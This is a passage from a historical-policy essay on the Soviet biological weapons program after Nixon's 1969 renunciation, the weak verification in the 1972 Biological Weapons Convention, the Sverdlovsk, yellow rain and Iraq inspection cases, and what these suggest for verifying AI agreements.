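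The civilian half of the organization is also fairly well established. American and European aid programs later paid to convert Biopreparat and Ministry of Agriculture sites to peaceful work, and outsiders could see them. The present director of a Moscow institute said in a published interview that the government had assigned the work by decree to five institutes of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and the microbiological industry. He describes it as a biosecurity effort, but his list overlaps with the defectors' list.

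Much less is certain about the military half, because the three Ministry of Defense institutes remain closed. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of the book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports that the two interviewed about a dozen former weapons scientists and dozens of other people over roughly a decade. They learned more from these interviews than from declassified records. The scientists had picked up what they knew of military plans from officers, at work or in relaxed moments. It is now a crime in Russia to reveal information about the old program, so new witnesses are unlikely to come forward.

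Leitenberg and Zilinskas also worked largely from the same interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They sometimes disagree even on simple facts. Zilinskas dates Pasechnik's defection to March 1989, while Leitenberg dates it to late October.

Alibek is the best-known witness and the source of some of the most alarming claims. He ran one of the largest production plants before becoming Biopreparat's deputy director, so he knew a great deal about manufacturing. According to *The Bioweapons Problem*, a Substack essay by alexwasburne, Alibek claimed in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that by 1987 the Soviet Union could produce over 5,000 tons of weaponized anthrax a year. This is consistent with Leitenberg's estimate of thousands of tons from the reserve factories, but both figures probably come from people who worked for Biopreparat. Both also describe production capacity, which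 is easily mistaken for a stockpile.

Alibek's claim about missiles is much weaker. According to the essay, he said the Soviet Union sought to put anthrax in the warheads of intercontinental missiles and aim them at New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead. The book concludes that no system for the missile in question, the SS-18, "was ever completed, none was ever tested". Alibek had not mentioned such a system when American officials questioned him after his defection. Soviet engineers do seem to have started a project of this kind in the 1970s, but it stalled. Alibek may have heard of a real plan and described it as more advanced than it was. His position at Biopreparat gave him no special knowledge of missiles, which belonged to the military.

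*Bioweapons*, an unsigned online research summary, says that Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. The figure is plausible for an organization with dozens of facilities, one of which had 4,200 employees, but no public payroll or other Soviet record confirms it. It also depends on whom one counts. If the share of people with F clearance had been the same everywhere as at Vector, only 200 to 300 employees would officially have known what they were working on. Thousands of others did the experiments and ran the equipment, and some staff made ordinary medicines. Critics can reasonably cite the 30,000 to 40,000 figure to show how much the Soviet Union invested, but not as a count of weapons scientists.

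### What the program achieved by 1990

The program's leaders wanted to use genetic engineering to create agents that would defeat vaccines and antibiotics and that doctors would struggle to identify. In one project, scientists tried to combine genetic material from different viruses. No other country's weapons program had attempted anything similar.

By 1990, according to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union had shown in trials that 13 agents worked with their delivery systems. Zaikov's memorandum to Gorbachev gives a similar figure, 12 by 1985. Zilinskas lists 15 agents that the second-generation program turned into weapons, though his count may be higher because it includes four that cause livestock diseases. Seven of the 15, including anthrax, plague and smallpox, were already on his list for the first generation. The new ones included Marburg virus, which has no proven vaccine or treatment and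 kills most of the people it infects.

Leitenberg says that the Soviet stockpiles of 1990 still consisted of classical strains, without genetic modification. Engineered agents had reached the testing stage but had not replaced the older stocks. Part of the Ministry of Defense had never been enthusiastic about genetic engineering and kept using traditional methods. The Politburo had discussed destroying the stockpiles since 1986, while keeping the rest of the program, and destruction apparently began late in 1989.

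The delivery systems were also limited. Soviet forces had spray tanks for medium bombers and small bombs for aircraft. Leitenberg concludes that neither could reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so the targets would have been in Europe or China. Many of the scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed named China. Zilinskas also considers the possibility that the Soviet Union might have spread smallpox or plague among Americans who had survived a nuclear war. That would have required a way to deliver the pathogens across an ocean, and Leitenberg found no sign of one.

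This does not make the program a failure, because classical anthrax is deadly and Soviet bombers could reach large NATO forces and whole cities. But after almost twenty years of work on engineered weapons, the Soviet Union had none in its stockpile at the end. The case can serve as a warning about an arsenal of older agents, a large reserve of factories and an advanced research program, but the evidence does not support popular accounts of engineered weapons aimed at American cities.

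### What critics of the renunciation still have to prove

The expansion followed Nixon's announcement, but that doesn't show that the announcement caused it. Soviet leaders may have made their decision at the end of 1971 because they saw an opening, or because they listened to biologists such as Yuri Ovchinnikov, who wanted money for modern genetics. Critics have to show that the leadership would have decided differently if the Army had kept Pine Bluff open. This is difficult because the Soviet Union had also expanded its program after 1945, when the United States was not restraining its own. Zilinskas names the American, British and Canadian programs as one likely reason for that earlier expansion.

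Critics also have to show that the expansion did damage that the United States could have avoided by keeping biological weapons. The Soviet Union never used its arsenal against the United States or openly threatened to. It could hardly have made such a threat while denying that the weapons existed, and Zilinskas notes that secrecy removed any deterrent value they had. The danger to the United States was therefore mainly that the Soviet Union might have used them in a war.

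The critics' strongest argument concerns a war in Europe. If Soviet bombers had attacked NATO ports and airfields with biological weapons, an American president might have wanted to retaliate in kind, as Wheeler had argued. But the president would still have had chemical weapons, which have no incubation period. To make the argument convincing, critics would need some evidence that Soviet commanders feared biological retaliation more than chemical or nuclear retaliation. Nobody has produced any, and the military archives that might contain it are closed.

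If the United States had gone on developing weapons at Fort Detrick for another twenty years, it might even have helped the Soviet program by giving Soviet scientists much more to copy. Leitenberg finds that almost every direction of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American program before 1969. The Federation of American Scientists notes that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled a declassified American design.

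A more modest criticism is that the renunciation made Washington complacent about what Moscow was doing. Leitenberg and Zilinskas do call American intelligence on the subject "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s. But they also call it "relatively thin" for the years before 1972. For most of that time the United States had a large biological weapons program of its own, and it still knew very little about the Soviet one.

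## The view that the fault lay in a treaty without inspections

Some observers accept that Nixon was right to give up biological weapons but think governments made a mistake over the next two years by settling for a treaty that nobody could check. Nicholas Sims, a British scholar of the BWC, made this argument in the journal Disarmament Diplomacy in 2001. He wrote that most member states had apparently hoped to get "the advantages of biological disarmament on the cheap", and he listed 1971, 1981 and 1991 as missed chances to strengthen the treaty.

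This view is right only if governments could realistically have agreed on a stronger treaty and inspectors could have told a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. The second condition is harder to establish.

### What the British draft offered

Critics of the BWC often treat the British draft of 1969 as a stronger treaty that could have been adopted instead. Leitenberg told Congress that American and Soviet negotiators deleted two of its key provisions, on-site verification and a ban on research. He is right about the research ban, but the draft contained no system of on-site verification.

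Fred Mulley, a Foreign Office minister, introduced the draft in Geneva on July 10, 1969, and CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces the text. Parties would have promised never to use biological weapons, not to produce or acquire them, and not to do research aimed at producing them. They would have had three months to destroy any stocks.

A country that believed someone had attacked it with biological weapons could complain directly to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate and report to the Security Council. A country that only suspected another of producing them had to persuade the Security Council to order an investigation, which any permanent member could veto. Parties promised to cooperate with investigators in both cases, but investigators would not have visited a laboratory until someone complained about it.

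In a written answer in Hansard's *Geneva disarmament committee draft treaty*, the minister George Thomson explained that Britain had left inspection out of its draft treaty because many states would find it unacceptably intrusive. He added that even with inspection there would be "no guarantee against clandestine production".

In October 1969 an official at the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1969) made the same case in a letter to Meselson. He wrote that Britain had never claimed to offer verification and preferred an unverified ban to no ban. He admitted that a country accused of production could destroy the evidence before investigators arrived, but he thought it much easier to check a charge against particular people at a particular place than to prove that nobody anywhere was breaking the rules. He was more hopeful about investigating an attack, because the pattern of disease might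 reveal what had happened.

Leitenberg may have meant these investigations, since investigating an attack would have required visiting the site. But they were responses to accusations and would not have given inspectors regular access to Soviet plants.

The official also explained in his letter why Britain could accept such a weak arrangement. He could not imagine the superpowers using germs against each other when they had nuclear weapons. He worried about countries without nuclear weapons, which might want a "poor man's bomb" and would not sign a ban unless the superpowers did. Soviet compliance therefore mattered less to Britain than the Soviet signature, which it needed to get those countries to sign.

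### What the final treaty left out

For almost two years the Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. It changed its position on March 30, 1971, when it submitted a separate draft on biological weapons and toxins. In a White House memorandum from the same day, *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, Guhin told Kissinger that Moscow had moved substantially toward the American position. He thought the Soviet government was assuming that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol, but ratification took four more years.

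The Soviet text survives as the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Communist Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling* (1971). It covered toxins, which the first British draft did not, but it was weaker in most other respects.

| Provision | British draft, July 1969 | Soviet draft, March 1971 | Treaty as signed, April 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of biological weapons | Banned | No ban | No separate ban, but the preamble states the aim of excluding use |
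| Research aimed at production | Banned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Toxins | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Complaint about an attack | Secretary-General investigates | Goes to the Security Council | Goes to the Security Council |
| Complaint about production | Goes to the Security Council | Goes to the Security Council | Goes to the Security Council |
| Help for a party under attack | Promised | Not mentioned | Promised, if the Security Council finds that a violation has endangered the party |
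| Routine inspections | None | None | None |

The American government decided to negotiate on the basis of the Soviet draft. In a spring 1971 memorandum to Nixon, *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, Kissinger reported Secretary of State Rogers's view that the Soviet draft's lack of a ban on use was its most important difference from the British text. Rogers did not want to insist on such a ban, since a country without biological weapons could not use them. American negotiators planned instead to reject any wording that implied that the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides.

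The Soviet draft left out the ban on research. Neither Kissinger nor Rogers mentioned the ban, and the American papers contain no sign that anyone in Washington tried to restore it. The United States had its own reason to welcome the omission, because the ban was hard to reconcile with the research exception in NSDM 35.

Britain did push for the ban on use. Joseph Godber, another Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in November 1971 that this had been Britain's main effort in that year's negotiations (Hansard, 1971). An absolute ban would have closed the gap left by the reservations to the Geneva Protocol.

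The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971) lists ten other governments that suggested stronger procedures for checking compliance, including Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Sweden. These governments had limited influence because the United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the conference and did most of the negotiating between themselves. On August 5, 1971, the two countries submitted identical drafts of the treaty.

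The next day's Financial Times reported that Britain had refused to sponsor the resulting text, according to a headline listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. Britain had joined the sponsors by September 28, after some changes to the text. Godber called it the best compromise available and warned that reopening it could endanger the whole treaty.

*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes that the two superpowers considerably watered down the British proposal. The study suggests that both governments were using the talks to prepare for negotiations on nuclear weapons, which mattered more to them.

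### Why Washington accepted a treaty it could not verify

Kissinger gave Nixon three reasons for accepting a treaty without inspections. He argued that inspection could work only if it was extraordinarily intrusive, and Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American sites. He also argued that the weapons were of doubtful use, and that the United States would benefit from binding other countries to a policy it had already adopted alone. Every agency agreed, including the Defense Department.

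The last of these reasons supports Tucker and Mahan's point in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009) that the United States had less reason to demand checks because it had already disarmed. A government that gives up a useful weapon in return for a promise wants to know whether the other side is keeping its word. Nixon had given up the weapons regardless of what Moscow did, so any Soviet compliance was an added benefit.

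The renunciation made the treaty easier to reach, but it also made American officials less demanding about its terms. That makes it harder to praise the renunciation while condemning the treaty.

Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons was not the only reason the treaty lacked inspections. Britain had ruled them out months earlier. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspectors on its territory, and it was about to expand a program that it would have had to hide from them. If the United States had insisted on inspections in 1971, there would most likely have been no treaty. Governments did not conclude a chemical weapons ban with inspections until 1993.

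Without the BWC, the Soviet program would have violated no agreement as long as nobody used the weapons. American officials would have had much weaker grounds to demand an explanation in 1980 or to tell Gorbachev in 1990 to close the program. The realistic options in 1971 were probably the treaty as written or a slightly better one that kept the British procedure for investigating attacks.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

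The treaty got its first serious test in April 1979, when people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. The city, in the Urals, had one of the three military biological institutes. Rumors reached the West, and in March 1980 the Carter administration asked Moscow what had happened. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals.

The story was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and people in the region had caught it from animals before. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present their evidence, and Meselson, who had helped arrange the visit, found the account plausible. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at the military institute but could not prove it from outside.

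Meselson could investigate on site only after the Soviet Union collapsed. He took a team to the city in 1992, and members returned in 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers worked from an official list of the dead, gravestones, and interviews with survivors and relatives. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden their autopsy notes and tissue samples from the authorities. The notes and samples indicated that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

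Meselson and colleagues published their results in Science as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. The team mapped where the patients had lived and worked and found that most had been in a narrow strip running from the military compound to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line, in villages up to about 50 kilometers away. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday, April 2, shortly before the first people fell ill.

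Bad meat would have made people sick wherever families bought and ate it, with no reason for the cases to line up with the wind. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military site. This finding alone did not prove that the institute was making weapons, since a defensive laboratory can also have an accident. The map confirmed what Yeltsin had acknowledged two years earlier, in 1992, that the military was to blame.

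The Foreign Office official was right in 1969 that the pattern of disease could settle such a case. But the British draft would not have helped in 1979. It allowed only a country that believed itself under attack to go directly to the Secretary-General, and the people who died in Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens. The United States would have had to take its suspicion to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

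A treaty right to inspect on demand might have changed the outcome. Investigators who arrived within a few weeks could have interviewed patients in the hospitals and drawn much the same map without entering a laboratory. The Soviet government could have refused, but a refusal would have been harder to defend than the claim that tainted meat caused the outbreak. Sverdlovsk is therefore the best evidence that inspections would have made a difference.

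### The charge of "yellow rain"

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people became ill and died. An American laboratory had reported finding the toxins in a few samples. If the charge was true, the Soviet Union had broken both the Geneva Protocol and the BWC.

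Meselson doubted it. He, the bee biologist Thomas Seeley and several colleagues examined the yellow spots that refugees had brought out on leaves and stones. They found that the spots were largely pollen that bees had digested, and proposed that the spots were droppings from wild honeybees, which sometimes leave the nest in large numbers to defecate. On a trip to Thailand, members of the group were caught in a shower of bee droppings. Other government laboratories, including the British one at Porton Down, tested further samples for the toxins and found none.

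The United States has never withdrawn the accusation. Some analysts still think the refugees' testimony points to chemical attacks of some kind, even if the yellow spots came from bees. But the physical evidence for a toxin weapon is poor, and the accusation was probably a false alarm.

The UN General Assembly asked for an investigation, but the governments of Laos and Cambodia would not admit the experts, who had to work mainly from refugee camps and reached no firm conclusion. The British draft would have had little effect here either, because the accused governments controlled the territory and had no reason to file complaints against themselves.

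By the early 1980s, the United States had made one accusation that turned out to be right and another that was probably wrong. Outsiders had no reliable way to tell which was right, and Meselson, one of the best-qualified people in the world to judge, was skeptical of both. Besides helping to catch a guilty government, inspections could have helped to clear an innocent one, a benefit that defenders of the treaty rarely acknowledge.

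### Defections and admissions

Pasechnik's defection gave Western governments an account from someone who had run part of the program, which ten years of arguing over Sverdlovsk had not produced. British and American officials questioned him, and in mid-March 1990 the two governments jointly asked Moscow to shut the program down. Leitenberg writes that President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and their senior officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev kept denying that there was a program to shut down.

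Alibek, who had worked at Biopreparat's headquarters, defected in 1992 and added his account. That year the United States pressed Yeltsin into publicly admitting that the offensive program had existed. Leitenberg says Yeltsin promised to abolish it and dismiss the officials who had run it, but left them in their jobs.

The treaty was signed in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. If Pasechnik defected in October 1989, as Leitenberg says, Western governments got solid confirmation of the secret program seventeen and a half years after the signing and about fourteen and a half years after the treaty took effect. The public didn't get it until 1992, almost twenty years after the signing and almost seventeen after the treaty took effect.

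The treaty's own procedures did almost nothing to end this delay. An accident raised the suspicion, and Pasechnik confirmed it after he defected. If he had stayed in Leningrad, the Soviet government might have kept the program secret until its own collapse.

### What inspectors saw in the 1990s

In January 1991, the Soviet government let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites, including Obolensk and Vector. David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, later described the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). At Obolensk, the hosts used quarantine rules as an excuse to keep the experts out of some laboratories and test chambers. At Vector, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The experts still saw enough to be confident that the work was offensive.

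In December 1991 a Soviet delegation toured American sites in return. Alibek, who was a member, later said the trip convinced him that the United States had given up its program, but his superiors wanted the delegation to report the opposite. His disillusionment contributed to his decision to leave the country, and he became the most important defector after Pasechnik.

By September 1992, American and British officials believed that the program was continuing despite Yeltsin's promises. They got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, in which it agreed to open the Ministry of Defense's biological sites to visits. Western teams visited additional civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams visited facilities in the United States and Britain, including a plant owned by the drug company Pfizer.

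Russia never opened the military institutes. Leitenberg writes that Russian negotiators "ran these negotiations into the ground" between 1993 and 1996, when the talks ended. President Clinton appealed repeatedly to Yeltsin, who had lost interest.

The process failed for political reasons. The experts could interpret what they saw, but no one could make Russia show them the rest. A formal inspection treaty would have faced the same difficulty whenever a government decided that refusing a visit would harm it less than allowing one.

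### Whether inspectors could recognize weapons work

The 1991 visits tested inspection under favorable conditions, because Pasechnik had already told the experts what to look for. Routine inspectors in 1980 would not have had that information. They would have met staff repeating a cover story that some of them believed, and found equipment that vaccine laboratories also use.

Iraq is a harder test of this view, because after the 1991 Gulf War UN inspectors had far more power there than any treaty is likely to give them. In 1991 they visited Al Hakam, the main biological weapons plant, which Iraq told them produced animal feed. The inspectors were suspicious but could not discredit this account until 1995. They did so mainly by tracing imports of material for growing bacteria, which came to far more than Iraqi hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological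 agents, but did not admit to filling weapons with them until August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

In Iraq, intrusive inspectors with access to trade records did expose a hidden program after four years. They succeeded largely because the quantities did not fit the civilian explanation. This suggests that inspectors in the Soviet Union would have had their best chance at the large reserve factories, where they could have asked why a country at peace needed so much capacity. They would have found it much harder to show that a geneticist studying antibiotic resistance was working on weapons, since medical researchers study it too.

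A Royal Society study group concluded in the 1990s that many problems of compliance and verification remained unsolved, and that only some of them were scientific. One reason is that the general purpose criterion would require inspectors to judge intentions.

Even imperfect inspections would have made the Soviet program more expensive and riskier to run. Its managers would have had to clean laboratories, rehearse the staff and move the most incriminating work to closed military sites. Leaders who knew a surprise visit was possible might have settled for a smaller program. Nobody can say whether they would have, but the program's managers had already put great effort into hiding it from foreigners who had no right to inspect it.

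### The inspection protocol that the United States rejected

After the Cold War, most parties to the BWC tried to add verification to the treaty. A group of experts studied possible methods from 1992 to 1994. A special conference then set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to every party, to draft a legally binding agreement that could include verification. By 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text. Governments would have declared their most relevant facilities and accepted visits to them, and any party could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

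In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the text and the whole approach. Arms Control Today reported that the administration considered the draft too flawed to repair and biological weapons "inherently unverifiable". American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheater but would expose secrets of drug companies and of US biological defenses.

The second concern had a basis that few people knew about at the time. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had been running secret projects to study biological threats. In one, a team had bought commercial equipment and built a small plant to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting notice. The government considered this work defensive, and NSDM 35 had permitted defensive research since 1969, but foreign inspectors might have judged it differently.

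The American argument about cheaters also had some merit. Visits to declared facilities work best in countries that declare honestly, and the Soviet Union would presumably have declared Obolensk and Vector as civilian institutes and prepared them for the visits. But the draft also provided for investigations on request, and those could have mattered in a case like Sverdlovsk.

In 1969 British ministers had considered inspection futile, but by 2004 British officials wanted the United States to reconsider verification. Partly for that reason, they proposed that year to update the Secretary-General's procedures for investigating alleged attacks. Those procedures had revived an idea that the superpowers removed from the treaty in 1971. The Security Council and the General Assembly endorsed them in 1988, according to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018), so the Secretary-General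 can now investigate an alleged attack outside the BWC.

### The comparison with chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the usual model for a better BWC. Its members declare their stocks and many of their chemical plants, and inspectors from a permanent organization in The Hague visit them. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. Dando and Whitby (2025) think that an effective BWC would need similar declarations, visits and inspections, though they consider rapid strengthening unlikely for now.

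Inspectors under the chemical treaty confirmed the destruction of all the weapons that governments declared, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. The treaty has been much less effective against hidden weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017. The next year, according to the British government, Russian military intelligence officers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons. In the treaty's first twenty-five years, no member demanded a short-notice inspection.

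The comparison partly supports the critics of the BWC. With an inspection system of this kind, the Soviet Union would probably have struggled to keep both large stockpiles and a network of reserve factories. It could more easily have kept a research program and a small stock of seed cultures from which to grow new supplies. Destroying a stockpile removes more of the danger for chemical weapons than for biological ones, because chemical weapons do not reproduce.

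### Verification since 2022

In December 2022, a review conference of the BWC set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. Its agenda included compliance and verification, which the parties had not discussed in a formal negotiation since 2001. The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 but did not, and CBW Events lists its work as running from 2023 into 2026. It decides by consensus, so any one government can hold up the result.

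In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had previously called biological weapons unverifiable, so this was a change of position, but Trump did not explain how the system would work.

Software could plausibly help with the kind of detective work that exposed Al Hakam. It could compare trade records, scientific publications and satellite images across many countries and flag purchases that do not fit their stated purpose. It could not get inspectors into a closed building. Governments would also have to agree on who trains the system and what data it uses, and a country it flagged would dispute the result.

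Russia, whose three military institutes remain closed to outsiders, shows how much would remain uncertain. For years the State Department reported only that it could not tell whether Russia had ended the Soviet program. Since 2021, including in its 2025 report, it has assessed that Russia maintains an offensive program in violation of the BWC, which Russia denies.

The public evidence is thin. In 2024 the Washington Post published satellite images of new construction at Sergiev Posad (formerly Zagorsk), the site of one of the three institutes. Experts told the newspaper that the buildings looked like high-security laboratories. Defensive research would also require such laboratories. The State Department may have better, secret information, but other governments have to take its word for it, much as they did over Sverdlovsk and yellow rain.

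### How AI governance researchers use the case

Researchers who study possible agreements on AI often cite the BWC as a warning about promises that nobody can check. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares international agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology and on export controls, including the powers each created and known cases of cheating. It concludes that an AI agreement would need robust verification. Thierer had drawn a more pessimistic lesson from the Soviet violation of the BWC.

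The history strongly supports part of the verification lesson. The Soviet Union signed a ban and broke it on a huge scale, and no one could prove it for at least fourteen years. Anyone who proposes an AI agreement without checks has to explain why the same thing would not happen again.

The Soviet violation of the BWC is weaker evidence that inspections would have made the Soviet Union comply. The Soviet leadership never faced an inspection treaty for biological weapons, so the violation cannot show how it would have behaved under one. The Trilateral visits and the inspections in Iraq are more informative, and their results are mixed. AI researchers who want to know whether verification works should rely on those cases more than on the BWC's lack of inspections.

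Inspection proposals can overlook the role individuals play in exposing violations. Pasechnik and Alibek provided more useful information than any satellite, and the pathologists in Sverdlovsk preserved evidence at considerable personal risk. An AI agreement would benefit from protecting employees who report violations, whatever technical monitoring it included.

How much of the BWC's difficulty an AI agreement would share depends on what it banned. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concluded that, with enough preparation, governments could reduce the problems of checking AI development to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed. Its argument applies mainly to AI systems that need thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors could locate and count. If governments instead banned AI work based on its purpose, inspectors would have to judge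 intentions, as they would under the BWC.

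## Whether the American decision caused the Soviet expansion

Critics who blame the renunciation for the Soviet program often treat three different claims as one: that the program expanded after the renunciation, that Soviet leaders expanded it in response, and that they would not have expanded it otherwise.

A reliable date would establish the order of events. To show that the Soviet expansion was a response to Nixon's announcement, historians would need evidence that the decision-makers had it in mind, such as a memorandum, meeting minutes or a participant's memory. To show that the expansion depended on the renunciation, they would need good reason to think the plan would have failed if the United States had kept its weapons. Even a Soviet memorandum that cited Nixon would not prove this, because officials often cite the latest news to support something they already wanted.

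The Soviet documents that would settle the question remain closed, and Zilinskas writes that the officers and officials who ran the program have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or was offensive. The Soviet papers now available, including a set that Hoffman (2010) released through the National Security Archive, date from the last years of the Cold War and contain little about why an earlier leadership expanded the program.

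### What the dates allow

Zilinskas gives a period of 1969 to 1971, and Leitenberg dates the decision to the end of it. Soviet leaders may have agreed on the idea early in that period and approved a full plan only at the end. Two more orders followed in 1973, a Defense Ministry decree in January and a Central Committee decision in June. Zilinskas cites them as the legal basis for the 15th Directorate, the program's new military management.

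The date matters because Soviet leaders had different information about the American program at each stage.

| When Soviet leaders might have decided | State of the American program | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 25, 1969 | Active, but under review | The United States had a large program and had renounced nothing |
| 1970 | Renounced, with the stocks still in place | Nixon had made a promise; false reports said a secret program continued |
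| End of 1971 | Destruction under way since July | The press had reported the destruction; the superpowers had agreed on a draft treaty |
| 1973 | Stocks destroyed, laboratories being converted | Soviet officials had also visited a former weapons site |

The Soviet decision to expand probably came after Nixon's renunciation of November 25, 1969, so it could have been a response to it. The main scientific proposal for the new program seems to date from 1970 or early 1971. But Soviet leaders had already called for new preparations in the secret decree of August 1967, when the American program was active and Nixon was not yet president.

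### Ovchinnikov's campaign

Most of the former weapons scientists who spoke to Leitenberg and Zilinskas credited the new program to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist from Moscow. He had joined the Communist Party in 1962, at 28, and was a full member of the Academy of Sciences by 1970. In the early 1970s he became one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, and he also advised the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production.

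Ovchinnikov wanted to rebuild Soviet biology after the damage Lysenko had done. He had many contacts in the West and probably heard from them how fast genetics was moving there. Zilinskas infers that Ovchinnikov sought military money because it was the quickest way to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal. The Wall Street Journal printed a different version in 1984, with vaccines instead of drugs and a virus instead of a weapon.

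Pasechnik, the first defector, said that Ovchinnikov set out his plan in a memorandum to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. Pasechnik never read the memorandum, but friends at the Academy of Sciences had told him what was in it. Ovchinnikov had supposedly modeled it on a physicist's 1938 letter urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. It called for a long commitment and large state resources, on the scale of the Soviet nuclear program.

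Better evidence comes from the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who met Ovchinnikov in Moscow in June 1985 and took notes on what he said. Ovchinnikov told him that he had won Brezhnev's personal backing to modernize Soviet biology through molecular genetics. He talked about medicine and farming and, as one would expect, not about weapons. The notes support the claim that Ovchinnikov had access to Brezhnev and wanted to rebuild the science. Several former weapons scientists also said that he had no personal interest in biological weapons and used them to gain influence and direct money to researchers he favored.

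Ovchinnikov could have made this case whether or not Nixon had given up the American biological weapons. According to Zilinskas, Ovchinnikov probably warned Soviet leaders that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to create new pathogens. The warning would have been easier to believe if the United States had still openly run a biological weapons program. After November 1969, he had to persuade the leaders that the Americans were lying or would change their minds.

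Advances in genetics could also explain the timing. Aleksandr Baev, a colleague of Ovchinnikov's at the academy, recalled that a paper in Nature by the American biologist Jonathan Beckwith, whose group had isolated a set of bacterial genes, helped draw him to the new genetics. The paper came out on November 22, 1969, three days before Nixon's announcement. A Soviet program that started in the following two years could have been a reaction to either event, or to neither.

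Genetic engineering was barely available. In 1972, researchers in Paul Berg's laboratory in California published their first experiment combining DNA from different sources. If Soviet leaders made their decision by the end of 1971, they were relying on a forecast by Ovchinnikov and his colleagues, and the earlier they decided, the less evidence they had that it was right.

### Smirnov and the officers who wanted to stop

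Ovchinnikov could interest Brezhnev in biology, but he also needed an ally in the Defense Ministry, because Brezhnev disliked military questions and left most choices about weapons to the ministry. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the General Staff, told Hines's interviewers that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

His ally was Yefim Smirnov, the army doctor who ran the existing program. During the Second World War Smirnov arranged the evacuation of about 100,000 wounded soldiers from Kharkov, for which Stalin gave him a medal normally reserved for commanders. Domaradskij, who knew him through the program, called him "our apologist for biological warfare."

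In the late 1960s Smirnov had to defend the program against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that the American decision may have strengthened these officers' case, since the United States had apparently concluded that biological weapons had little military use.

Zilinskas suggests that some Soviet officers may have cited Nixon's decision to argue against spending on biological weapons. If they did, the renunciation initially pushed Soviet policy toward restraint. The evidence is thin, because Zilinskas names no officer who made this argument. But it makes sense that a general who wanted the money for missiles would point out that the Americans had worked on biological weapons for 25 years and then given them up. Critics who reject this account for lack of documents have to apply the same standard to their own claim that Soviet leaders saw the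 renunciation as an opportunity.

Zilinskas thinks Smirnov answered his opponents by arguing that Nixon's announcement was a trick, and that the Americans had closed the Army's laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies. The accusation was false, but the Army had used outside contractors before 1969, placing 288 research contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 industrial firms.

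American publications gave Smirnov more material. In November 1970 Military Review, a US Army journal, ran an article called "Ethnic Weapons" about hypothetical agents that would affect some populations more than others. In the Soviet Union, an article like this in an official journal almost always meant the government approved of the idea, so Soviet officers may have mistaken one author's speculation for American policy. Zilinskas also cites a 1977 article in which two retired Soviet generals accused the United States of developing "genetic weapons," but it appeared too late to have influenced the original decision.

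### The United States and China as military reasons

The Soviet General Staff had its own reasons to want new weapons. In the early 1970s its planners thought the United States was ahead in missile quality, multiple-warhead missiles and systems for controlling nuclear forces. They expected the Soviet Union to come out of a nuclear war worse off than its enemy. Nixon's decision didn't change this, because it left American nuclear forces as they were.

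Soviet planners also told Hines's team that they usually developed new weapons in response to American ones, and the team found that Soviet military research was "reactive and imitative in most instances." This is a problem for critics of the renunciation, because a military that copied American weapons had less reason to expand its biological program after the Americans gave theirs up, unless it thought the American program was continuing.

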